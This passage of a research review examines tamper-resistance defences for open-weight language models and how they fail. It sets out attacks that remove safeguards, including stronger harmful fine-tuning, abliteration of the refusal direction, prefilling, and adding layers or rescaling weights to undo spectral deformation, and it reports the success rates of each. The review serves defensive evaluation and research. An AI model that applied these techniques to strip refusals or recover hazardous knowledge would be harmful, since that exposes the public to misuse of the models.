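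These comparisons used the default settings from each defence's original paper, which might have put the defences at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR for each model, using a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Tuning helped considerably in some cases, such as Booster on Qwen3-8B, where harmfulness after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. It also reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

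### Departing from the simulated attack

Many defences train a model against an attack that the defender has chosen. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the real attack differs from that one. They varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning settings and the starting weights, one at a time.

Their four methods, IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CondNum, come mainly from work on images. In the main tests, an attacker fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to imitate a particular artist. The researchers measured protection as

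protection = 100 × (U_original − U_immunised) / U_original

where U is how well the model imitates the artist after the attack. If the attacker reached a similarity of 0.8 with the original model and 0.6 with the immunised one, protection would be 25. A score of 0 means the defence made no difference, and a negative score means that it helped the attacker.

Against the attack the defences were designed to resist, IMMA scored 18 to 24 across five artists, and CLAMP scored 18 to 40. Increasing the learning rate tenfold lowered these scores to 1 to 5 for IMMA and 1 to 24 for CLAMP. The average score for MIMA, which protects several artists at once, fell from 21 to −5. Rescaling the attention weights without changing the model's output also reduced the protection that IMMA and CLAMP gave every artist. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used a similar rescaling on language models.

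When the researchers also captioned the attacker's training pictures with a description of the style instead of the artist's name, IMMA's scores fell to between 6 and 12. An analysis of the weights suggests that much of the protection was tied to the name rather than the style. The changes made by immunisation acted 58 to 111 times as strongly on the protected artist's name as on a random direction, compared with 11 to 15 times for other artists' names.

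Li and colleagues tried to prepare the generator for this by immunising it with five captions instead of one, but the attack with a description still lowered protection to between 4 and 13. All five captions contained the artist's name, so including descriptions without the name might work better. Preparing for the attacker's higher learning rate did not restore protection either.

The researchers tested only CLAMP on language models, using three small models with about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the immunised models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of test requests. The researchers then used the immunised models' gradients to find text to add to the requests in the attacker's training data. After fine-tuning on this altered data, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 82% of test requests.

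CLAMP's low figure came partly from a weak attack. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the published protection score implies that even the original model answered only about 6% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. With the altered data, the original model answered 58% and the immunised one 60%, according to the same judge, so CLAMP no longer made a difference.

Some protection survived in other tests. On one set of vehicle photographs, CondNum still scored about 27 after the researchers altered the attacker's images to defeat it. The study better supports its title's claim that these methods are unreliable than a claim that they never work.

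### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM with two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The first, often called abliteration, removes the refusal direction from the weights. It is a version of the weight orthogonalisation that Wang and colleagues had tried on SEAM. The second, prefilling, supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after abliteration, on three sets of harmful prompts.

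| Prompts | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection, and the attack did not trigger the collapse that SEAM was designed to cause. In a separate test with a single edited version of the SEAM model, MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. Prefilling alone was much weaker on models of this size, raising SEAM's rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

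For these figures, the researchers made 96 edited versions of each model and counted the attack on a prompt as successful if any version gave a harmful answer. When they used one version, chosen by testing the versions on other prompts, the attack on SEAM succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails prompts and 84% of AdvBench prompts, but only 8% of HarmBench prompts. With five versions, it succeeded on 90% of HarmBench prompts.

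TAR appears to have done better, though its results are inconsistent. On HarmBench, abliteration succeeded 33% of the time in the main comparison but 77% in the analysis of smaller attack budgets, for the same full search. On BeaverTails, it succeeded 26% of the time in the main comparison and 83% in a later experiment. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own TAR models, using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64. It is therefore difficult to say how much TAR resists abliteration.

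They then trained models against simulated abliteration, as TAR does against simulated fine-tuning. On the Llama model, this reduced the success of abliteration from 99% to 65% but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks. Combining it with TAR reduced the success of abliteration to 67% and that of fine-tuning from 77% to 43%. Protection against one kind of attack did not carry over to the other, and even with both defences the model still answered many harmful requests.

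*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that research on tamper resistance focuses too much on fine-tuning. People who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort, without changing the weights. The paper tests such attacks on three models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive defence and a model that received safety training during pretraining.

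### Did the defences fail or did the tests go too far?

A defence can fail a test because the attack is one it was never claimed to resist. Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as a method for building safeguards that survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and they did not consider other kinds of tampering. RepNoise is also limited to fine-tuning, and its developers acknowledged that a high learning rate could defeat it. Removing a refusal direction is therefore outside both threat models. Vaccine and Booster were developed in research on fine-tuning services, where the company limits what an attacker can do, so 3,375 steps of purely harmful training is a harsher attack than their designers had in mind.

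Most of Qi and colleagues' tests used the published models, with fine-tuning as the attack and, in several cases, exactly the settings from the original papers. A defence that fails because someone shuffled the fine-tuning examples has failed at what it claimed to do. Tamirisa and colleagues limit their conclusion to the "red-teaming evaluation that we consider", which is accurate but gives a developer little assurance about attacks outside it.

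Qi and colleagues suggest that defences should state their limits as makers of safes do. One common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would specify the kinds of attack, the number of steps and the range of settings, so that outside testers could check it.

Whether an attack falls within a paper's threat model matters much less to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because attackers have no reason to stay within it. If someone can remove refusals in a few minutes by editing the weights, making fine-tuning slower does not delay them. This applies mainly to refusals, because abliteration cannot teach a model hazardous knowledge that it lacks. Kuo and colleagues tested the refusal version of TAR, which had shown only small benefits in its original paper, but did not test whether the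 same edits recover knowledge from the biosecurity version.

### What a fair test requires

The studies above suggest that testers should tune the attack separately for each model, because the same settings can work on one model and fail on another for reasons unrelated to the defence. They should also tune the defender's settings for each model, as the improvement in Booster shows. Testers should repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the most successful run as well as the average.

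The attack should continue well past the point where the defender's simulation stopped. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from research on image classifiers, doubling the number of attack steps to see whether success increases. If it does, the first test was too short. No test can be long enough to prove permanent resistance, and Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that VAA's result on Zephyr might not hold under a longer attack.

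Harmfulness and general ability need separate measurements throughout the run, starting with the released model. TAR's results on school mathematics show that one multiple-choice benchmark is not enough to measure general ability. Harmfulness scores can also be misleading, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more specific and convincing answers. Hossain and colleagues found that, after tampering, instruction-trained Llama models refused about as often as the corresponding base models but scored slightly higher, apparently because they wrote better answers.

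Every defended model also needs to be compared with the same model without the defence, after both have gone through the same attack. Without this comparison, a weak attack makes the defence look strong, as nearly happened with CLAMP on language models. A different undefended model is not a good substitute, because models start with different levels of knowledge and differ in how readily they comply with harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 for harmfulness in TamperBench before any tampering.

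A test should include attacks designed for the particular defence and attacks that involve no training. Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack on TAR by working out why the others had failed. Such analysis takes expertise and cannot be fully automated, so a standard set of attacks is better at showing that a defence is weak than that it is strong.

Doing all this takes a lot of resources, and no study described here does everything on the list. Hossain and colleagues searched many settings. Zloczower and colleagues followed each attack for thousands of steps but used only one seed. Qi and colleagues repeated their attacks but examined only two defences.

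### Scoring the whole attack

A measurement taken only at the end of an attack cannot distinguish a model that resisted for most of the run from one that failed immediately. Dahlgren and Muhamed designed TamperTest's score to capture the difference. They multiply safety by capability at each point in the attack and then integrate over the run:

tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

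Here t is the training step and T is the length of the attack. The integral is the area under the combined-score curve, which TamperTest estimates by testing the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. The published results lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be the area divided by T, which is the average score over the run.

Suppose two models start with a combined score of 0.45 and end at 0.20. The first stays at 0.45 until step 400 and then falls, while the second falls to 0.20 by step 100 and stays there. If the score changes in a straight line between tests, the first model averages 0.425 over the run and the second averages 0.225. Testing only at the start and end would give both models the same results.

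Multiplying safety by capability before integrating also matters. A model could be perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25. The integral would be 0, because the model was never safe and capable at the same time. Testers who care more about one quantity can raise it to a higher power before multiplying.

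Among the eleven models in TamperTest, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358, and TAR scored lowest, at about 0.15. A high score can come from strong general ability or from knowing little about hazardous biology, so the score does not isolate the effect of a defence. The difference in score between a defended model and the same model without the defence is a better measure of that effect.

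TamperTest does not quite provide that comparison. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activity during safety training, scored 0.321. The nearest undefended model, Llama 3.1, scored 0.316. This gap of 0.005 is smaller than the 0.022 change the researchers got by altering the batch size of the attack on Llama 3.1. They also used only 100 questions per benchmark and one learning rate for every model, so small differences in the ranking mean little. TAR's low score is harder to dismiss, because Qi and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss of ability with different tests.

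## What has been proved about the limits of resistance

In independent tests, most defences failed against longer training, a better learning rate or a different kind of attack. Those tests cannot show whether a better design would have resisted these attacks. A model that takes a billion training steps to corrupt is about as safe as one that nobody can corrupt, so a developer only needs the attack to require enough computation. Theorists have therefore asked whether a developer can make the attack require as much computation as they like, and whether any measurement of the released model can guarantee a minimum amount.

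### Why sharp curvature forces small steps

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight, θ, and has its minimum at zero:

ℓ(θ) = ½cθ²

The number c is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weight changes. The gradient is cθ, so one training step gives

θ ← θ − ηcθ = (1 − ηc)θ

If the learning rate η is 1/c, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. If η is above 2/c, each step overshoots and leaves the weight further from the minimum than before, so training diverges. A curvature of 1 allows learning rates up to 2, while a curvature of a million allows them only up to 0.000002.

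When a model has more than one weight, the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. Suppose one weight has a curvature of a million and another has a curvature of 1. The learning rate has to stay near 0.000001, so the second weight covers only a millionth of its remaining distance at each step and needs about 693,000 steps to get halfway. A defender who could add one very sharp direction to a model would slow training in the others.

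For a whole model, the corresponding quantity is the smoothness constant, L (the loss is ℓ in these formulas). It is the smallest number that satisfies

‖∇ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of weight settings x and y. L is at least as large as the sharpest curvature, and the best learning rate for plain gradient descent is 1/L. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues start from two standard results about the number of steps, k, that guarantees success:

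plain gradient descent: k ≥ (L‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ / ε)²

Nesterov's accelerated method: k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε) − 1

θ₀ is the released weights, and θ\* is a point where the gradient is zero. For plain gradient descent, ε is how small the gradient has to become; for Nesterov's method, it is how close the loss has to come to its minimum. Nesterov's result assumes a bowl-shaped loss, and no method that uses only gradients can do fundamentally better on the hardest such losses. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100 million for plain gradient descent and by about 100 for Nesterov's method.

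The formulas also contain the distance ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues see little hope of increasing it, because pretrained weights are already close to good weights for most tasks. They also considered trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks and extremely hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. The remaining option for a defender is to change L.

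### Spectral deformation

The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that the sharpest curvature of the loss is at least a product that includes the matrix's largest singular value. Raising that singular value therefore raises the curvature, unless the matrix is poorly aligned with the parts of the network around it.

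Spectral deformation multiplies the largest few singular values of selected matrices by a factor α. It also adds a layer next to each matrix that undoes this scaling, so the model's outputs stay the same.

A model with one weight shows the effect on training. Suppose the weight is 2, so the model doubles its input. The defender replaces it with a weight of 20,000 followed by an added weight of 0.0001, which gives the same answers. Someone then trains both versions for one step on an input of 1 with a correct answer of 3, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.00001. In the original, the weight moves from 2 to 2.00001. In the deformed version, the gradient for the added weight is 20,000 times as large, so that weight moves from 0.0001 to 0.2001 and the model's answer changes from 2 to about 4,002.

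An attacker would avoid the jump that wrecks the model by using a learning rate of a few billionths. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues note that many language models stop learning at rates below about one millionth, because the updates become too small to have an effect.

In the main experiments, the researchers deformed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The procedure takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. Even when α was a billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point.

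The table shows the results of attacks on versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each percentage is an average final score, either accuracy on WMDP biology questions or the share of answers that were harmful. A run stopped when its score passed 60% or when its perplexity doubled, which counted as divergence.

| α | Biology, learning rate 0.000001 | Biology, learning rate 0.00003 | Refusals, learning rate 0.000001 | Refusals, learning rate 0.00003 |
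|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deformation) | 62% after 120 steps | 65% after 33 steps | 62% after 293 steps | 75% after 40 steps |
| 1,000 | 42%; some runs diverged | 22%; all diverged | 67% after 33 steps; some diverged | 25%; some diverged |
| 10,000 | 20%; all diverged | 19%; all diverged | 62% after 13 steps; some diverged | 16%; all diverged |
| 1,000,000 | 22%; all diverged | 18%; all diverged | 4%; all diverged | 3%; all diverged |

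A multiplier of 10,000 was enough to stop the model from relearning biology, but protecting refusals at every learning rate required a multiplier of one million. Smaller multipliers could help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training until they are large enough to make it diverge. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the number of steps needed to remove refusals from 293 to about 33.

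The same thing happened with gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers attacked with LoRA. Without deformation, the attack passed 60% after 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest rate, the runs reached an average of 67% in about 16 steps, though at least one also diverged. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged within about ten steps.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested whether three optimisers that estimate curvature, or reshape their updates to cope with it, could get round the defence. Sophia diverged on every run at a multiplier of 1,000, AdaHessian at 10,000 and Muon at 100,000. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate curvature one weight at a time, whereas spectral deformation puts the sharpest curvature in the interactions between layers. Newton's method also failed to get round the defence in a toy problem small enough to compute the curvature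 exactly.

The deformation blocks harmless training too, though Rosati, Carbo and colleagues cite later work on controlling curvature only for particular kinds of data.

### What it costs to undo

The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. By adding at most (k − 1)n layers, the attacker can reduce this maximum to

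M^(1/k)

without changing the model's answers. The theorem works because a single large stretch is equivalent to several smaller ones in a row. If M is a million, k = 2 leaves factors of 1,000, since 1,000 × 1,000 is a million. With k = 3, the factors are 100.

This puts the defender at a disadvantage. Suppose that training works again once every factor is down to some level r. The attacker then needs

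k = log M / log r

If r is 100, a multiplier of a million requires k = 3, and a multiplier of a trillion requires k = 6. The defender has to square M to double k, while the size of the attacker's model grows only in proportion to k. The defender also cannot keep squaring M, because the largest number in the standard 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which by this formula would require a k of about 20.

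Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested the theorem by deforming one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and training the model on biology questions at a learning rate of 0.00003. Each cell in the table gives the factor that remained, followed by the number of steps the model took to reach about 60% accuracy.

| α | No layers added | One added (k = 2) | Two added (k = 3) | Three added (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
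| 100,000 | 100,000: diverged | 316: 130 steps | 46: 80 steps | 18: 30 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000: diverged | 1,000: diverged | 100: 100 steps | 32: 30 steps |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000: diverged | 31,623: diverged | 1,000: diverged | 178: 30 steps |

Every attack with a remaining factor of 316 or less succeeded, and every attack with 1,000 or more failed. For this model and learning rate, r therefore lies between those numbers.

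Deforming every layer forced the attacker to enlarge the model more. The researchers tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, which grew to 876 million with the added layers. To undo multipliers of 100,000, a million and 10 million, the attacker had to make the deformed model about four, six and ten times larger. The required size rose more steeply than the formula predicts. When many layers are deformed, even moderate factors multiply together, so the attacker has to reduce each one further. Long chains of added layers can also make training unstable.

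An attacker would need at most this much effort, and possibly less. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could merge the compensating layers in their design with the adjacent layers. They did not try to hide the compensating layers, because the theorem would still apply if they did.

### Which defences the theorem covers

The proof assumes a network that alternates weight matrices with fixed activation functions, the simple operations applied to each number between layers. It also assumes that the network's inputs are limited in size and that the activation functions do not magnify differences between their inputs. Language models come close to meeting these conditions, and the researchers argue that the result extends to attention layers. The result might not apply to an unusual architecture.

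Under these assumptions, the data and activation functions can add only limited curvature. A defender has to use the weight matrices to increase curvature without limit, and the attacker can spread any large singular value in them over more layers.

In places, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude more broadly that this attack works on any open-weight defence that tries to maximise the time harmful training takes. Their analysis of earlier defences does not support that. They measured the singular values of models protected by TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods, and found them close to those of the original Llama model. These defences do not work by raising L, so the theorem does not rule them out.

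These defenses seem to work in the opposite way, by leaving the model in a flat region of the loss. When RepNoise and two of the unlearning methods resisted an attack, the gradients became very small and the loss stopped changing. The researchers suspected that this flatness would be easy to disturb. They applied spectral deformation, with a multiplier of only 10, to 20 layers of each of seven defended models that had stayed below 60% accuracy on biology for 510 steps at the lowest learning rate. Six then passed 60%, after about 23 to 196 steps. The seventh, TAR, averaged 51%, and at least one of its runs diverged.

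This experiment shows that those particular defences are brittle. It does not prove that every defence based on flatness must be.

### Removing the information

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that the absence of harmful information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that an attack will take a long time. The case for data filtering and unlearning rests partly on the idea that it ought to, because the attacker would have to supply all of that information.

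They define a certificate as a rule that takes some measurement γ of the released model and gives a number of steps, B, that every attack in a given family must take:

B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ; family)

where τ is the hitting time. A certificate of one step is worthless, because any attack on a model that is still safe takes at least one.

They examine mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between a model's output and a coin toss is one bit if the output always reveals the result, and zero if the output is the same for heads and tails. For data filtering, they consider the information the weights carry about a set of harmful documents. For unlearning, they consider the information the model's internal representation of a question carries about the correct answer.

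Their counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer to the harmful question is also x, and the model outputs ax. The developer releases it with a = 0. It outputs 0 for every input, so its output reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a gradient of −1 at the start. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

a ← 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

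and the model now answers every question correctly.

The example also covers filtering if the developer gives the model a second weight for a useful task and trains only that weight, using only harmless data. The released weights are then independent of the harmful documents, so both kinds of mutual information are zero, yet the attack still takes one step. A certificate that depends on mutual information alone therefore cannot guarantee more than one step when that information is zero.

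A pretrained model can resemble this example, in which the input already contains the answer. A model trained without documents on biological threats may still have learned a lot of general biology, which an attacker can build on. A model can therefore be independent of a set of documents and still contain information about their subject.

A model with two weights shows why the learning time can vary so much. It outputs abx, and the correct answer is again x. If the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, one step at a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1 and solves the task. If both weights are 0, both gradients are 0, so this kind of training never changes the weights. The two releases give identical outputs and contain the same amount of information, but the hitting time is one step for the first and infinite for the second. An attacker could still train the second release by changing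 its weights slightly first.

An attacker can often rescale a model's weights without changing its outputs. Rescaling also leaves the mutual information unchanged, so a certificate has to give the same number for every rescaled version, and that number cannot exceed the hitting time of the fastest one. In this way, rescaling queries and keys could remove the small advantage of the filtered Deep Ignorance model.

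Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found a larger effect in BERT-Tiny after training it to forget the difference between two categories of news. In a single run, relearning took 280 steps before they rescaled the queries and keys and 25 steps afterwards. Without rescaling, relearning took an average of 252 steps over three runs, while a model with random weights had not learned the task after 1,000. The forgetting had therefore removed much less than pretraining had supplied.

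The order of training can also change the hitting time without changing the information. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Developers train it on one harmful example, whose answer is 1 or −1, and two harmless examples, whose answer is 0. The learning rate is 0.5. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the harmless examples shrink the weight to 0.125 or −0.125. In both cases the weight's sign identifies the harmful answer. At the same learning rate, an attacker needs two steps to bring the loss on that answer down to 0.01 in the first case and three in the second.

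To guarantee resistance, a developer would need a limit on how much progress an attack can make at each step. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues suggest starting with the tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes the model's outputs on others. They prove that if the kernel keeps directing training in a way that helps the attacker, the attack succeeds within a calculable number of steps. A certificate of resistance would instead have to show that the attack cannot succeed before a certain point. It would have to limit the size of the attacker's steps, account for changes in the kernel during the attack, and hold for every rescaling that the attacker could easily apply. Nobody has yet produced such a certificate for a large language model.

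### Making the harmful loss flat

In November 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, examined a weakness in the curvature argument. Earlier researchers had tried to slow harmful training by increasing the condition number, κ, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. The standard result for a bowl-shaped loss is

‖θₜ − θ\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²

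When κ is large, the right-hand side shrinks slowly. But it is only an upper bound on the attacker's distance from the solution after t steps, and the attacker might be much closer. In the earlier example with curvatures of a million and 1, κ is a million, but the attacker still finishes in one step if the harmful task requires changing only the sharply curved weight.

Nguyen and colleagues add a bound in the direction a defender needs. For small learning rates, it has roughly this form, where the gap is the difference between the current harmful loss and its minimum:

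gap after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × gap at release − (η/2) × weighted sum of squared gradients during the attack

To keep the gap large, a defender needs a large κ and small gradients. BECON is meant to provide both by leaving the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but almost flat. Spectral deformation instead makes the loss so sharp that training on any data diverges.

BECON adds three parts to ordinary safety training. The first, similar to Booster's penalty, penalizes how much a single harmful step lowers the harmful loss. The other two raise an estimate of the largest curvature and lower an estimate of the smallest. BECON estimates these curvatures from the gradients of small groups of harmful examples, because calculating them exactly would be impractical for a large model.

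The plateau term reduced harmful answers more than the curvature terms did in a test where 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Ordinary safety training left 23.9% of the model's answers harmful. Adding only the curvature terms reduced this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term reduced it to 10.4%, and adding both reduced it to 3.7%.

For the open-weight test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned defended Llama 2 models on harmful data alone. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after attacks at a learning rate of 0.00001.

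| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON gave the best protection at first but fell behind RepNoise by the 20th pass. Raising the learning rate also weakened BECON's protection. With five passes, a tenfold increase raised its share of harmful answers from 1.0% to 47.9%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

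The theory helps explain why, since the bound requires gradients to stay small throughout the attack, while BECON's training flattens the loss only around the released weights. An attacker who keeps training can reach weights where the loss is steeper. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training on the whole dataset at each step, neither of which is true of ordinary language-model fine-tuning. Rescaling the weights also changes the gradients, so an attacker might be able to steepen the flat region around BECON's released weights, as Rosati, Zeng and colleagues did with earlier defences.

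BECON reduced some of the model's general abilities. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on elementary science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on a test of everyday reasoning, but hardly changed on MMLU. After harmless fine-tuning, the model did better than the original at sorting news articles and slightly worse at mathematics.

### What remains possible

The proofs do not rule out making an attack considerably harder. An attacker who had to enlarge an 8-billion-parameter model tenfold would be fine-tuning 80 billion parameters, too many for a typical home computer. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also suggest combining spectral deformation with other defences, so that the attacker has to undo more than one. Since no certificate exists, a developer would have to measure the added difficulty by experiment, and Casper and colleagues note that there is little infrastructure for testing models against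 tampering.

Protection against accidents, in what Rosati, Zeng and colleagues call the safety regime, is a more realistic goal. The attacks in these proofs require someone to deliberately add layers or rescale weights, which a person fine-tuning a model for honest purposes has no reason to do. Nguyen and colleagues tested a case close to accidental harm by mixing harmful examples into mathematics problems. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the proportion of harmful answers rose from 10.7% to 27.9% with ordinary safety training, but only from 2.0% to 7.1% with BECON.

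Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say that filtering or unlearning may still slow an attack in practice. Their result rules out only a guarantee based on information alone.

For security against determined attackers, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend looking at methods that do not depend on making the attacker's training slow, such as hardware attestation and encryption. The theorem about adding layers does not apply to these methods.
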